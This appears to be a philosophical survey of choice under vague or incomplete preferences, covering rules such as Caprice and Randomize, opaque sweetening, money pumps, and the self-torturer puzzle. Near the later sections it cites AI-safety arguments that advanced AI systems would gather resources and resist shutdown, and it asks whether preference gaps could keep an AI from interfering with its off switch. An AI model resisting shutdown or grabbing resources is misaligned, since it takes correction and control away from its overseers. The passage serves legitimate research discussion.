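|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Decline | +10 | −90 |

If the machine instead gave her an even chance of surviving, investing would have an expected utility of 0 and declining −40, so she should invest. But in the Cabinet there is no probability of survival to use in that calculation. She knows every relevant fact, and they don't determine which column is correct. Caprice permits both acts, because each is best in one column.

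Williams notices that Caprice alone does little to determine what Alpha will do. A cautious Alpha might always decline, an optimistic one might always invest, and another might invest only above a certain prize. He doubts all these fixed policies. If her own survival is what matters to her, she should take account of Omega's welfare if and only if Omega is her. Always declining treats Omega as somebody else, and always investing treats Omega as her, but it is unsettled whether Omega is her. He argues that a threshold makes sense only on views he wants to avoid, such as that truth comes in degrees or that vague questions have hidden answers. This leaves an Alpha who sometimes invests and sometimes declines. Williams aims to work out a theory that would make this inconstancy rational, and he does not claim to have proved that it is right.

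The theory adds a rule called Randomize. The agent should choose at random, giving each act a chance equal to the share of precisifications on which it is best. If the two columns count equally, Alpha invests half the time. The donor would have about a 43 per cent chance of funding A and about a 57 per cent chance of funding B, and would never fund C.

Williams distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to randomise. Someone faced with two equally appealing cupcakes should just take one, and it would be strange to require them to choose a third option, flipping a coin. In the Cabinet, the distinction affects what is permitted. A fair coin that decides between investing and declining is worth 55 if Alpha is Omega, less than the 100 for investing, and −95 if she isn't, less than the −90 for declining. The coin is best in neither case, so Caprice forbids it, although it permits either act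 the coin might lead to. This is consistent but uncomfortable, because it forbids Alpha to leave the choice to a coin while requiring her own choice to be just as arbitrary.

Williams cites the way people talk about borderline cases as evidence for Randomize. A speaker who follows Randomize will call a reddish-orange patch red more often the more precisifications count it as red. The speaker will nearly always deny that the border between red and not red falls between two given neighbouring shades, since very few precisifications put it there. This matches how plausible people find each step of a sorites argument. But accurately describing what people say about colours is only weak support for a rule about what to do.

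The chances also depend on how one counts precisifications. If they are spread evenly over rates of exchange between art and relief rather than over weights, A is best on 60 per cent of them, not 43. A donor who follows Randomize has to decide which way of counting is right, and the goal doesn't determine that. Caprice is the only rule that doesn't require the donor to choose a way of counting.

### When it is indeterminate what is permitted

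The rules so far are meant to give a settled verdict about each option even when the goal is unsettled. One might instead leave the verdict unsettled too. The moral philosopher Tom Dougherty observes, in an example Bales repeats, that you may save a friend instead of a few strangers, but not instead of very many. For some number in between, it is presumably indeterminate whether saving the friend is permissible.

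Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, builds a general theory on this idea. She applies supervaluationism to the set of probability functions that represents a person's beliefs. An action is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every function, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible on none. If it is permissible on only some, its permissibility is indeterminate. She thinks other writers missed this view because they assumed that a decision theory must classify every action as permissible or impermissible. If we apply her theory to the donor's weights, funding C is determinately impermissible. It is indeterminate whether funding A is permissible, and the same is true of funding B.

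This fits the logic of vagueness. What is permissible depends on what is better, so if "better" is vague, it would be surprising if "permissible" were perfectly precise. But the donor still has to do something with the money. Williams objects in *Indeterminate Oughts* that Rinard's answer returns the agent to the original predicament. Someone who asks for advice because it is indeterminate what they ought to do learns only that it is indeterminate.

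Williams therefore separates what an agent objectively ought to do from the advice it can act on. An act is permissible in the advisory sense unless it is determinately impermissible in the objective sense. He argues that a neutral critic could not fault a choice that is permissible in the advisory sense. To blame the donor for funding A, a critic would have to insist that the correct weight is below 4/7, which isn't settled. The critic's judgement would then be as groundless as the donor's. But a neutral critic can fault the donor for choosing C, since C is not best at any weight.

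Bales argues that neither this advice nor Rinard's is right, because some options that are best on a precisification are still bad choices. Alice is about to enter the Cabinet, and it will be indeterminate whether the person who leaves it is Alice. She can choose one of three things:

- *Wealth*, in which the person who leaves receives $20,000.
- *Pittance*, in which that person receives $1.
- *Generous*, in which that person watches Alice's brother Bob receive $100,000.

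Alice wants money for herself. She hates Bob and would rather he were poor, but if she is there to see him get money, family duty makes her value it as much as money of her own. She doesn't care about anyone else's money. So if Alice is the person who leaves, Generous is best, then Wealth, then Pittance. If she isn't, Generous is worst, and Wealth and Pittance are tied for best because a stranger gets the money either way.

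Pittance is therefore among the best options on one precisification. Caprice and Williams's advice both permit it. On Rinard's view, it is indeterminate whether Alice may choose it. But choosing it would be absurd, because Wealth is never worse and may be better. A critic can say so without deciding who leaves the Cabinet, so Pittance isn't immune to neutral criticism.

The donor could face the same problem. A project scoring 2 on art and 10 on relief is worth 6.8 at a weight of 0.4, the same as B, and is worse than B at every other admissible weight. Caprice allows the donor to choose it because of the single tie. Sen's rule does too if "definitely worse" means worse at every weight. The agent can avoid this by ruling out any option if some alternative is at least as good on every precisification and better on at least one. Dubra and colleagues defined strict preference this way, so a rule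 that forbids choosing an option when the agent strictly prefers another already avoids the mistake.

Bales proposes two replacements for the advice he rejects, one for people who reject hedging and one for people who accept it. The first, which he calls Modest, amounts to Caprice without the dominated options, so it allows A and B. For people who accept hedging, he considers allowing every option that isn't dominated. This is Sen's rule with the stricter definition, and it allows C as well. He finds it too permissive. Suppose Bertha, who is purely selfish, can have $100 before entering the Cabinet, have $1,000 go to the person who leaves, or have $50.01 go to each.

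| | Same person | Different person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 before | 100.00 | 100.00 | 200.00 |
| $50.01 each | 100.02 | 50.01 | 150.03 |
| $1,000 after | 1,000.00 | 0.00 | 1,000.00 |

Splitting the money isn't dominated, because it beats taking $100 by two cents if Bertha is the person who leaves. If she isn't, it costs her $49.99. Bales thinks that is a bad hedge. He recommends choosing the option with the largest sum of values across precisifications, or the largest weighted sum if some precisifications should count for more, which is the averaging rule again. It works well for Bertha because both columns are in dollars paid to her, a natural common scale. The donor's case has no such scale, so the rule picks B or A depending on the units.

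Some theories of vagueness hold that truth comes in degrees. On these theories, Williams suggests, an agent can choose the option for which "this is permissible" has the highest degree of truth. For example, you have promised to bring a bower bird something blue, and you can bring a blue plastic spoon or a greenish-blue fork. You should obviously bring the spoon. The rule gives this result because the spoon keeps the promise to the full degree, while some rival theories have trouble with the case. But if the degree of truth is the share of precisifications on which an option is permissible, the result can depend on how they are counted. The donor should fund B when counting by weight and A when counting by rate of exchange. The rule therefore works best when one option is permissible on every precisification.

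None of these rules is safe for every kind of goal. Without a common scale, Modest seems to be the donor's best guide, because it never recommends an option that the goal gives definite grounds to reject, though it may not give a unique answer. When there is a common scale, Bertha's example shows that ignoring the sizes of the gains and losses can be a mistake.

### Does a justified choice need a positive comparison?

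Chang would reject some of the choices these rules allow. She thinks that when no positive relation between the options justifies a choice, people can only plump for one arbitrarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this view, which she calls comparativism, differs from optimisation in counting parity as a justifying relation.

The donor meets her condition if A and B are on a par, and also if "better" is vague. In the vague case, some positive relation holds between A and B on every precisification, but it is indeterminate which project is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may therefore be indeterminate which choice is justified. So on the vagueness view, comparativism leads back to something like Rinard's position.

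Chang and Sen's real disagreement is about incomparability. Raz took the permissive view, arguing that if there are reasons for each of two incommensurable options, those reasons justify choosing either. Suppose the donor could also throw the money away, which would do nothing for art or relief. A is definitely better than that. A donor who funds A can therefore explain why they funded a project at all, what A will achieve, and that no available option is better. That seems to be enough for them to have acted reasonably, even if they can't explain why they chose A over B.

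C is a problem for comparativism from the other direction. On Hájek and Rabinowicz's account, each admissible weight gives a permissible ranking of the projects. A reasonable donor may prefer C to A (at a weight of 0.4, for example) or A to C, so the two are on a par by Rabinowicz's definition. The same is true of C and B. If being on a par with each alternative is enough to justify a choice, funding C is justified. But no permissible ranking puts C above both A and B, so a donor who settled on any one ranking would choose something else. A parity theorist who accepts this model therefore has reason to consider whole rankings, not only how an option compares with each rival separately.

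### Adding a coin toss

Uncertainty makes the problem harder, even when only two options are available. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, starts with the familiar small-improvement pattern. Let A+ be project A with 0.2 points added to both scores, as before, and let B+ be project B with the same addition. B+ scores 5.2 and 8.2 and is worth 8.2 − 3*w*. A fair coin will decide which project receives the money, and the donor must choose between two ways of using the coin:

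| | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A+ | B+ | 6.2 + 0.5*w* |
| Y | B | A | 6 + 0.5*w* |

X's expected value is 0.2 higher than Y's at every weight. But if the coin lands heads, X leads to A+ and Y to B, and if it lands tails, X leads to B+ and Y to A. Neither outcome is definitely better in either case. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening, because the agent knows that X will add an improvement (the sweetening) but not which outcome it will improve.

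Hare thinks you should take the sugar, because X gives each project the same chance as Y does, but in a better version. He calls his general theory Prospectism. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody (2019) summarises it roughly as the view that you should choose the option with the best prospects, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possible outcomes. To apply it, you consider every coherent way of completing the agent's preferences. Any completion that uses expected utility must favour X, because A+ and B+ together are worth more than A and B together.

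The rival theory, Deferentialism, bases your choice on what you would prefer if you were fully informed. If you knew how the coin had landed, you would have no preference between the outcomes of X and Y. You already know this, so according to Deferentialism you need not prefer X beforehand. *The Limits of Kindness*, a review of Hare's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, illustrates both theories with a rescue. You may have no preference between saving one person in three hours and a different person in two and a half. But if you don't know who is where, everyone's prospects are better if you take the shorter route, and that seems to count in its favour. Hare calls the choice between the theories "a difficult, open problem" but favours Prospectism.

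Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend the permission to choose Y. They start from dominance, the principle that you should choose an act that does at least as well as its rival in every state and better in some. (The states must not depend on the act. Someone who hears an air-raid siren can't reason that they will either die or survive and would rather skip the shelter in either case, because sheltering affects whether they survive.) Dominance doesn't settle the choice when outcomes can't be ranked, so they propose a weaker principle, Competitiveness, which permits an act if its outcome in every state is no worse than its rivals'. Y seems to pass this test, and if it does, Prospectism is wrong to forbid it.

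### Vague outcomes and outcomes with a gap

Whether Y passes depends on whether the comparison between A and B is vague or involves a real gap. If "better" is vague, Y does not pass. X's outcome is better on heads whenever *w* is above about 0.543, and better on tails whenever *w* is below 0.6. These ranges overlap, so every admissible weight falls in at least one of them. At every weight, then, Y's outcome is worse in at least one state, and the claim that it is no worse in either state is definitely false. Only the state in which Y does worse is indeterminate. A supervaluationist who maximises expected value on each precisification can therefore take the sugar and still accept Competitiveness.

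If there is a gap, it is true that Y's outcome is no worse whether the coin lands heads or tails, so Y is competitive. This is one of the few cases where vagueness and parity lead to different advice, and the hardest arguments concern agents with real gaps.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that even such agents must choose X. They defend the principle that you should prefer one gamble to another if it gives you the same chances of outcomes you prefer. In their example, one gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, while another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. You should prefer the first, even though it pays less on tails, because it offers even chances of $4 and $2 instead of $3 and $1, and it doesn't matter which side of the coin goes with which prize.

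Francis and Gustafsson reply to the argument from deference with another coin toss. One gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and the other gives A on heads and A+ on tails. You should be indifferent between them now, even though you know you won't be once you see how the coin lands. So you can't always adopt in advance the attitudes you know you will have later. They note that Rabinowicz also makes this point. A defender of Y could say that we should defer about lacking a preference but not about lacking indifference. That might be true, but it needs an explanation.

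Miriam Schoenfield defends Y differently. As Francis and Gustafsson describe her argument, decision theory should serve our concern for outcomes, and X can't lead to an outcome we prefer to the one Y would have given us. They reply by looking at the considerations behind the overall ranking. Suppose the outcomes are careers in law and poetry, and the sugar is an extra dollar of salary. The two gambles are equally good for fulfilment, since each has an even chance of the poet's life, but the sweetened gamble is better for money. In the donor's case, X has a higher expected score than Y on both art (6.7 against 6.5) and relief (6.2 against 6). An agent who cares about art and relief, and about a project's overall rank only because of them, has two reasons to choose X and none to choose Y.

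This reply seems convincing when the values are separate quantities that the agent can average, but it is less clear that it applies to every gap. If two lives are hard to compare because of how their qualities fit together, there may be no list of considerations to add up across coin tosses.

Doody objects to Prospectism on the ground that it sometimes requires an option that is no better than the alternative and might be worse. A draw with three equally likely results shows how:

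| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A+ | B | A |
| Q | A | A+ | B |
| R | B | A | A+ |

All three gambles offer the same chances of the same outcomes. If both scores of Q's A+ rise by another 0.1 points, the improved Q has better prospects than P, so Prospectism requires the donor to prefer it. But the improved Q is definitely worse than P on result 1, and neither is definitely better on the other two results.

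Francis and Gustafsson show that a rule of preferring any gamble that is sometimes better than its rival and never worse leads to a cycle. In the original table, P is better than Q on result 1 and not worse on the others, so P should be preferred to Q. For the same reason, Q should be preferred to R, and R to P. They note that Ralf Bader had attempted a similar argument, but that his published example does not produce a cycle. Doody defends only a permission to choose such a gamble, which doesn't create cyclic preferences. Francis and Gustafsson reply that his reasons for the permission are equally reasons for the preference, which, if true, means he can't defend the permission alone.

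They also give a direct argument for X that doesn't depend on how we interpret our concern for outcomes. An agent is coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if the agent doesn't care which one comes with heads and which with tails.

1. If one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect, the agent should be coin-flip indifferent between them. With no gap involved, only the chances matter.
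2. Coin-flip indifference is transitive. The proof uses gambles with three equally likely results and swaps two outcomes at a time. At each step the outcome that stays in place can be ignored, by what decision theorists call the sure-thing principle.
3. Take a project that scores 1 on both counts. A is better than it in both respects, and so is B. The donor is therefore coin-flip indifferent between A and this poor project, and between the poor project and B.
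4. So the donor is coin-flip indifferent between A and B, and doesn't care whether Y gives B on heads and A on tails or the other way round.
5. With Y the other way round, X is better on both heads and tails. So the donor should prefer X to Y.

A critic could reject the sure-thing principle or transitivity, but both have strong independent support. The more obvious objection is to the first step, which Francis and Gustafsson concede may seem to assume most of what they want to prove. They reply that it concerns only outcomes the agent can compare, and that without it we would have to give up reasoning by chances almost entirely. Their reply seems right. Defending Y is much harder than it first appears, because the defender has to care which side of a fair coin goes with which prize, even in some cases where everything is easy to compare.

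### A lottery that beats a sure thing

Rejecting Y still leaves some oddities. Suppose the donor can fund C or toss a fair coin between A and B. The toss has an expected value of 6 + 0.5*w*, which is higher than C's at every weight, yet neither A nor B is definitely better than C. Preferring the toss therefore violates what Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, calls Negative Dominance, the principle that if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

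Negative Dominance holds for complete preferences. But Lederman proves that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, it conflicts with other plausible principles, including Independence, the condition on mixed lotteries that Dubra and colleagues assumed. He shows that a theory can consistently keep Negative Dominance and give up Independence. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody uses opaque sweetening to show that no decision theory for ambivalent agents can satisfy all of a handful of constraints that are each plausible.

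Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance. They describe a choice between a job that offers $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and a coin toss between two other jobs, one offering $100,000 with 55 days and the other $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts should prefer the sure job, even if they can't rank it against either of the other two. Similarly, the donor's toss has an expected score of 6.5 on art and 6 on relief, while C scores 6 on both.

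A supervaluationist can easily explain the violation. At every weight, at least one of A and B is better than C, though it is unsettled which. If the donor accepts this reasoning and can toss a coin between A and B, even Sen's rule excludes C, because the toss is definitely better. Maximin and minimax regret also rank the toss above C, since its lowest value is 6.2 against C's 6 and its largest regret is 0.6 against C's 0.8. C remains an option only if the donor cannot randomise or rejects Independence, as Lederman's theory does.

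## Can a goal with gaps guide a series of choices?

Suppose the donor has pledged this year's money to A+, the slightly improved version of project A, and can still change the pledge. An adviser suggests moving the money to B. The goal doesn't settle which of the two is better, so the donor may move it. A week later the adviser suggests moving it from B to the original A. The goal doesn't settle that comparison either, so the donor may move it again. After both switches the money goes to A, which is worth 0.2 points less than A+ at every admissible weight.

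No admissible weight makes both switches improvements. B is better than A+ only if *w*, the weight on art, is below about 0.543, and A is better than B only if *w* is above about 0.571. But both Caprice and Sen's rule allow the donor to make each switch when they are applied to one switch at a time.

### Being permitted to lose and being forced to lose

The stamp collector preferred every stamp she traded for, so she had a reason to make each trade. The donor's preferences don't favour either switch. Chang described a loss like the donor's in 1997. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump, because it needs only one slightly worsened, or "soured", version of an option. He calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at each step. The donor's pump is non-forcing, since nothing requires either switch. An exploiter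 couldn't rely on it to make money, because the donor might stop at B.

The philosophical argument, however, is about whether gaps are irrational, and an avoidable loss might still show that something is wrong. Gustafsson defends rational decomposition, the principle that if an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational but a series of choices is irrational, then at least one of the choices is irrational. A donor who knows that both offers are coming and accepts both has acted irrationally. So if the gap is not irrational, one of the switches must be.

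Gustafsson blames the first switch. The second gave up B for something no worse than B, and by then A+ was no longer available, so regretting it would be like regretting a sunk cost. He assumes that only the options still open matter to a choice, a principle called decision-tree separability. He also assumes that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent in fact does later. So a donor who sees both offers coming must refuse the first, even if they would have stopped at B. But a donor who refuses it loses nothing, so this pump doesn't show that gaps are irrational. To show that, Gustafsson needs a pump in which the agent can't avoid the loss.

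Rabinowicz rejects rational decomposition. If an agent is undecided between two complete rankings, one ranking may support the first trade and the other the second, while neither supports making both. He concludes that the series is irrational even though neither trade is irrational on its own. Gustafsson answers that an agent has to act at particular moments, so a fault that belongs only to the series could never guide them.

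If "better" is vague, the donor can accept the principle and keep the gap. Since no admissible weight supports both switches, it is definitely true that one of them was a mistake, though neither was definitely a mistake. An agent whose options are on a par or incomparable can't give this answer.

### Four offers that force a loss

Gustafsson's forcing version uses two more soured options, A− and B−, which are A and B each with 0.2 points taken off both scores. The donor starts with A+ and knows that four offers will come in this order. Accepting any of them ends the series.

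1. Switch to A.
2. Switch to A−.
3. Switch to B.
4. Switch to B−.

Refusing all four keeps A+. The donor works out what to do by starting from the end:

- At the fourth offer the choice is between A+ and B−. The donor has a gap between them and might take either.
- At the third, accepting gives B. Refusing might lead to B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything better than B. Caution therefore recommends accepting.
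- At the second, accepting gives A−, and refusing will lead to B. The donor has a gap here too and might do either.
- At the first, accepting gives A. Refusing might lead to A−, which is worse, or to B, which isn't better. Caution again recommends accepting.

So the donor takes A at once, although they could have kept A+ by saying no four times.

The argument depends on the rule of caution, which forbids an agent to enter a situation that might turn out worse and can't turn out better. The rule is sensible for dangers the agent can't control, but here the only danger is the donor's own choice at the fourth offer, and the donor can plan to keep A+. Gustafsson applies the rule even to an agent who is certain they will make the harmless choice. This is hard to accept, because it would require a donor who knows they will refuse B− to give up 0.2 points for protection against accepting it.

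Gustafsson discusses six ways in which an agent might stick to a plan. He objects to most of them because they have the agent act against its preferences, change them, or care about plans for their own sake. The "conservative approach" does none of these things, since the agent follows its plan only as long as it doesn't prefer to depart from it. Gustafsson grants that the forcing pump would fail if rationality required this, but he objects that nothing would be wrong with departing. The donor's only reason for not planning to take B− was that B was better, and by the fourth offer B is no longer available.

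At that point the goal gives the donor no reason to prefer either A+ or B− to the other, so the donor loses nothing by keeping to the plan. An agent that can predict it will keep to its plan can safely refuse the first three offers, whether or not departing from the plan would be irrational. The forcing pump is dangerous only to agents that can't make this prediction, or that accept Gustafsson's rule of caution.

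### Letting past choices count

Broome locates the fault in the relation between the two choices. He holds that someone who has formed an intention must act on it unless they repudiate it. A donor who decides on B and then moves to A has repudiated a decision. This describes what looks wrong with the double switch. But people are often free to change their minds, and if the goal doesn't rank A against B, it is hard to say why the donor may not change theirs.

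Williams has a more definite rule. He noticed the danger in the case of Alpha, who doesn't determinately survive her time in the Cabinet. After she invests, the broker offers to return half her money if she cancels the contract. Cancelling is best if she isn't Omega, so Caprice permits it, as it permitted investing. Doing both leaves her with half the money for her party and no riches, which is worse than declining at the start whether she is Omega or not. If Alpha chose at random on both occasions, she would invest and then cancel a quarter of the time.

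Williams's remedy is for the agent to keep a record of the precisifications not yet ruled out. After each act, the agent removes those on which the act was not permissible, and each later choice must be best on at least one that remains. Once the donor has switched from A+ to B, only weights up to about 0.543 remain. B is better than A at all of them, so the donor must refuse A.

Under Randomize, past choices also strongly influence judgements about borderline cases. Suppose there are 99 borderline patches, running from nearly red to nearly orange, so the limit of "red" could fall in 100 places. Someone who follows the rule and sees only the 91st patch has a 9 per cent chance of calling it red. If they have already called the first 90 red, only ten possible limits remain, and the 91st is red under nine of them, so the chance rises to 90 per cent. This fits the pressure people feel to keep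 giving the same answer. Williams admits that it doesn't fit the observation that people who finally say "not red" often take back their last few answers.

Adam Elga raised a difficulty for the rule. Suppose Alpha can invest, decline, or accept a payment worth 1 point to make the same choice five minutes later. Waiting seems obviously right, but if she expects to choose at random afterward, it is best on neither precisification. If she is Omega, waiting is worth 56 and investing now is worth 100. If she isn't Omega, waiting is worth −94 and declining now is worth −90.

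One of Williams's replies is that Alpha should choose between whole plans. "Wait, then invest" is worth 101 if she is Omega, and "wait, then decline" is worth −89 if she isn't, so the best plan starts with waiting either way. Nobody can plan for every contingency, so for other cases he suggests that Alpha evaluate her options on each precisification by assuming she will later do what it recommends. Elga's case is a problem for agents that expect to toss a mental coin later, but an agent can have gaps without expecting to.

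Williams leaves open what striking out a precisification means. The record of struck-out precisifications may only keep the donor's actions consistent, leaving their goal as vague as before. Or the donor may have decided, without good grounds, that art's weight is below 0.543. If the record is never cleared, the donor behaves in much the same way in either case. Each choice between unranked projects can remove more weights, so after enough years the donor may act almost as though only one were left.

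### Refusing what is worse than an option already passed up

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley proposes a less demanding way to avoid the loss. The paper is part of a debate about AI safety, in which writers had often cited theorems that supposedly show that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies, which leave it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. They inferred that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility, and often that such systems would gather resources and resist being shut down.

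Thornley replies that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has nothing to do with losses. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments remain, but they rest on assumptions that an agent or its designers might reject. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms of expected utility assume completeness, so a failure of the argument for completeness would undermine them too.

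Thornley rejects the assumption that an agent with gaps will ignore what it has turned down. He suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already refused. A donor who has given up A+ for B will then refuse A, because A is worse than A+. Refusing A doesn't go against the donor's preferences, because the donor doesn't prefer A to B.

Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming, and can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent passes up A to reach a choice between P and Q. To make the agent act against a preference, the policy would have to rule out the better option, say P, as worse than A, leaving only Q. But then Q would also be worse than A, by transitivity, and the agent wouldn't have passed up A for a choice between two worse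 options.

This proof requires foresight. If the donor gives up A+ for B, and B unexpectedly closes, the donor may have to choose between A and A−. Both are worse than A+, so the policy forbids both. The sensible course is to take A and blame the loss on bad luck, as an agent with complete preferences would have to do in the same position.

Thornley's policy and Williams's rule give the same result for the double switch but can differ in other cases. Suppose the donor chooses B over A+ this year and must choose between projects D and E next year. D scores 7 on art and 5 on relief, while E scores 5 and 7.5. D is better only if *w* is above about 0.556. Under Williams's rule, choosing B has already ruled out all those weights, so the donor must choose E. Thornley's policy allows D, because no other pair of projects is definitely better than B and D together.

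But no single weight makes B and D the best pair. Like project C in the one-off choice, they are acceptable only to those who allow compromises. Williams's rule therefore prevents a definite loss but also extends Caprice's ban on compromises to the whole series. An agent that only wants to avoid throwing value away doesn't need the rule.

### Does the agent still have gaps?

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) develops a formal rule similar to Thornley's. At each point the agent considers which of its remaining plans are acceptable, and discards any that are worse than an acceptable plan it could have followed earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule neither accepts a sure loss nor misses a sure gain, as long as its preferences contain no cycles like the stamp collector's. The result holds under uncertainty too. (If the chance of an event depends on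 what the agent plans to do afterwards, the agent has to predict its later choices by working backwards.)

So much consistency might close the gaps, so that as choices accumulate, the agent comes to act as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues that it doesn't happen when the agent can foresee its options, because the agent chooses between whole plans and several may be acceptable at the start. He says the same of unforeseen choices between options the agent already had in view.

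It can happen when new options appear. Suppose the donor gives up A+ for B, not knowing that anyone will offer A. When the offer comes, the policy makes the donor refuse it, so B now beats A in practice, although the goal still doesn't rank them. Petersen proves that this process has a limit. If options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options within a class but none from different classes, then choice always remains open between at least as many options as there are classes. But goals often don't divide options this way. The donor can compare A and B each with a project that scores 1 on both counts, but can't compare A with B.

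John Wentworth raised a more basic objection in the discussion that followed Petersen's post. On his reading, the agent picks a plan at the beginning and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens at the first step. Petersen answered that picking B from a menu of A, A+ and B doesn't show that the agent prefers B to A+, since it might pick A+ if offered the same menu again. Wentworth later suggested that they were talking about different things, since he was interested in the preferences that an agent's choices reveal, which might differ from those its designers had put in. Petersen replied that choices alone seldom reveal preferences.

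A version of the donor's coin toss shows how far each of them is right. B+ is B with 0.2 points added to both scores. On heads, the money will go to B unless the donor switches it to A+. On tails, it will go to A unless the donor switches it to B+. Neither switch is a definite improvement. The donor has to plan before the toss whether to switch on each outcome.

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Weights at which it is best |
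|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | B | A | 6 + 0.5*w* | none |
| Switch on heads only | A+ | A | 4.1 + 4*w* | 0.6 and above |
| Switch on tails only | B | B+ | 8.1 − 3*w* | about 0.543 and below |
| Always switch | A+ | B+ | 6.2 + 0.5*w* | between these |

As in the earlier coin toss, the sweetened gamble is better at every weight, so planning ahead rules out never switching. This removes some of the donor's freedom, because a donor who waited for the coin to land could have declined either switch. The other three plans remain acceptable, and each is best at some exact weight.

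Someone who watched the donor carry out one of these plans could therefore describe the donor as having a precise objective, which supports Wentworth. But the donor might adopt a different plan next time, and no single weight would then account for both. If an agent makes only one very long plan, there may be no next time, and the gaps in its goal will make little difference to anyone affected by the result. Wentworth had such a case in mind, because he was asking whether gaps could stop an AI system from interfering with its own off switch.

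### The self-torturer

Goals that leave open how much of something to do carry a different danger when someone acts on them one step at a time. The philosopher Warren Quinn published the standard example in 1990. In Elson's version, a woman wears a device that passes an electric current through her. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week she may turn it up by one setting, but never down, and every turn earns her $10,000. She can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, yet the highest are agonising, and she would give back all the money to return to 0. Each week it seems that she should turn the dial, but if she always does, she ends up in agony.

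Quinn concluded that the self-torturer's preferences are cyclic and that a theory of rational choice has to allow for them. Gustafsson replies with a money-pump argument that such preferences are irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), find that kind of answer unsatisfying by itself, because it doesn't explain what is wrong with preferences that seem so ordinary.

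They consider a better answer from Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, who let the woman try the settings many times and describe how each one feels. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent of the time. That would be evidence of a difference in pain that she can't notice in a single comparison, so at some point another turn will no longer be worth the money.

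Tenenbaum and Raffman object that she may care only about how she feels now. They also think the puzzle can arise when nothing is hidden. Suppose every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. A smoker may want each cigarette as it comes but not think a lifetime of smoking is worth getting cancer. Each choice is the same as the last, so there is no tipping point to find.

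Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution is to treat a pain-free life as a vague project, meaning one that isn't completed at any definite point. In their view, someone with such a project is required to take the means necessary to carry it out, which for this woman includes stopping before the pain ruins her life. She is also permitted to stop at various points for the sake of the project, even if one more turn would satisfy her preferences better at that moment.

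Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that people don't need permission to ignore their preferences, because weighing benefits and drawbacks doesn't lead to the highest setting. It seems to for the same reason that removing one grain at a time seems never to destroy a heap.

He first considers a shepherd who wants to build a cairn (a marker of piled stones) before dark. One stone never seems to make the difference between a cairn and a pile, so the shepherd always seems to have a reason to put off starting. In a precise version, a cairn needs 15 stones, each takes half an hour to move, and ten hours of daylight remain. The shepherd loses 4 points of leisure for each stone he moves, and the cairn is worth 200. He should relax for two and a half hours and then build, for a net gain of 140. If he starts any later, he won't finish the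 cairn, so "waiting another half-hour makes no difference" is false at exactly one point. If "cairn" is vague, the claim is still false at some point, but it is unsettled which one.

Tenenbaum and Raffman anticipated a comparison with heaps. They answered that the self-torturer asks at each step whether a little more pain is worth $10,000, rather than looking for the last bearable pain. Elson accepts this description but argues that "worth the money" can be vague in the same way. In his illustrative model, each turn's money adds 5 points, and the total pain at setting n is about 1.333^n. On these numbers, the tenth turn is worth taking, the eleventh isn't, and by the sixteenth she is worse off than when she began.

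Now suppose it is vague whether each turn's money is worth 4 points, 6, or something in between. The best place to stop is then setting 9, 10 or 11, but the goal doesn't determine which. She should definitely go as far as 9 and definitely not beyond 11. She doesn't need to remember her earlier choices, because the dial shows how far she has gone.

This explains cases where the pain grows noticeably or where the trade-off is vague. It doesn't help a self-torturer who, as Quinn stipulates, really prefers each setting to the one before. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, argues that even if advancing is always better, it may sometimes fail another condition on what she ought to do. Many philosophers say that she should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. White (2017) finds both this approach and Tenenbaum and Raffman's incomplete. A plan to stop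 at 10 is easy to defend if the eleventh turn isn't definitely better. If it is, she needs a reason to act against her preference at that point. The donor never needs such a reason, and neither does a self-torturer whose trade-off is merely vague.

### Goals with no definite finish

Tenenbaum and Raffman's main example of a vague project is writing a book. It is vague how good the book must be and how long it may reasonably take. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that writers don't usually aim at some vague level of "good enough". They want to write a better book and spend less time on it, so their goal comes in degrees and has no vague threshold for being finished. That seems right about many writers, but preferring better books and more free time doesn't settle how much quality is worth another month. That rate can be as vague as the donor's rate between art and relief.

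In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), Tenenbaum went further and argued that indeterminate ends are the normal case. People mostly pursue ends like health, friendship or a career through many actions over a long period, and these ends don't fix exactly what would count as achieving them. On his view, a theory of rationality should therefore start from the pursuit of such ends over time rather than from preferences between momentary options. Even if he is right, an agent still has to work out what to do on a given day.

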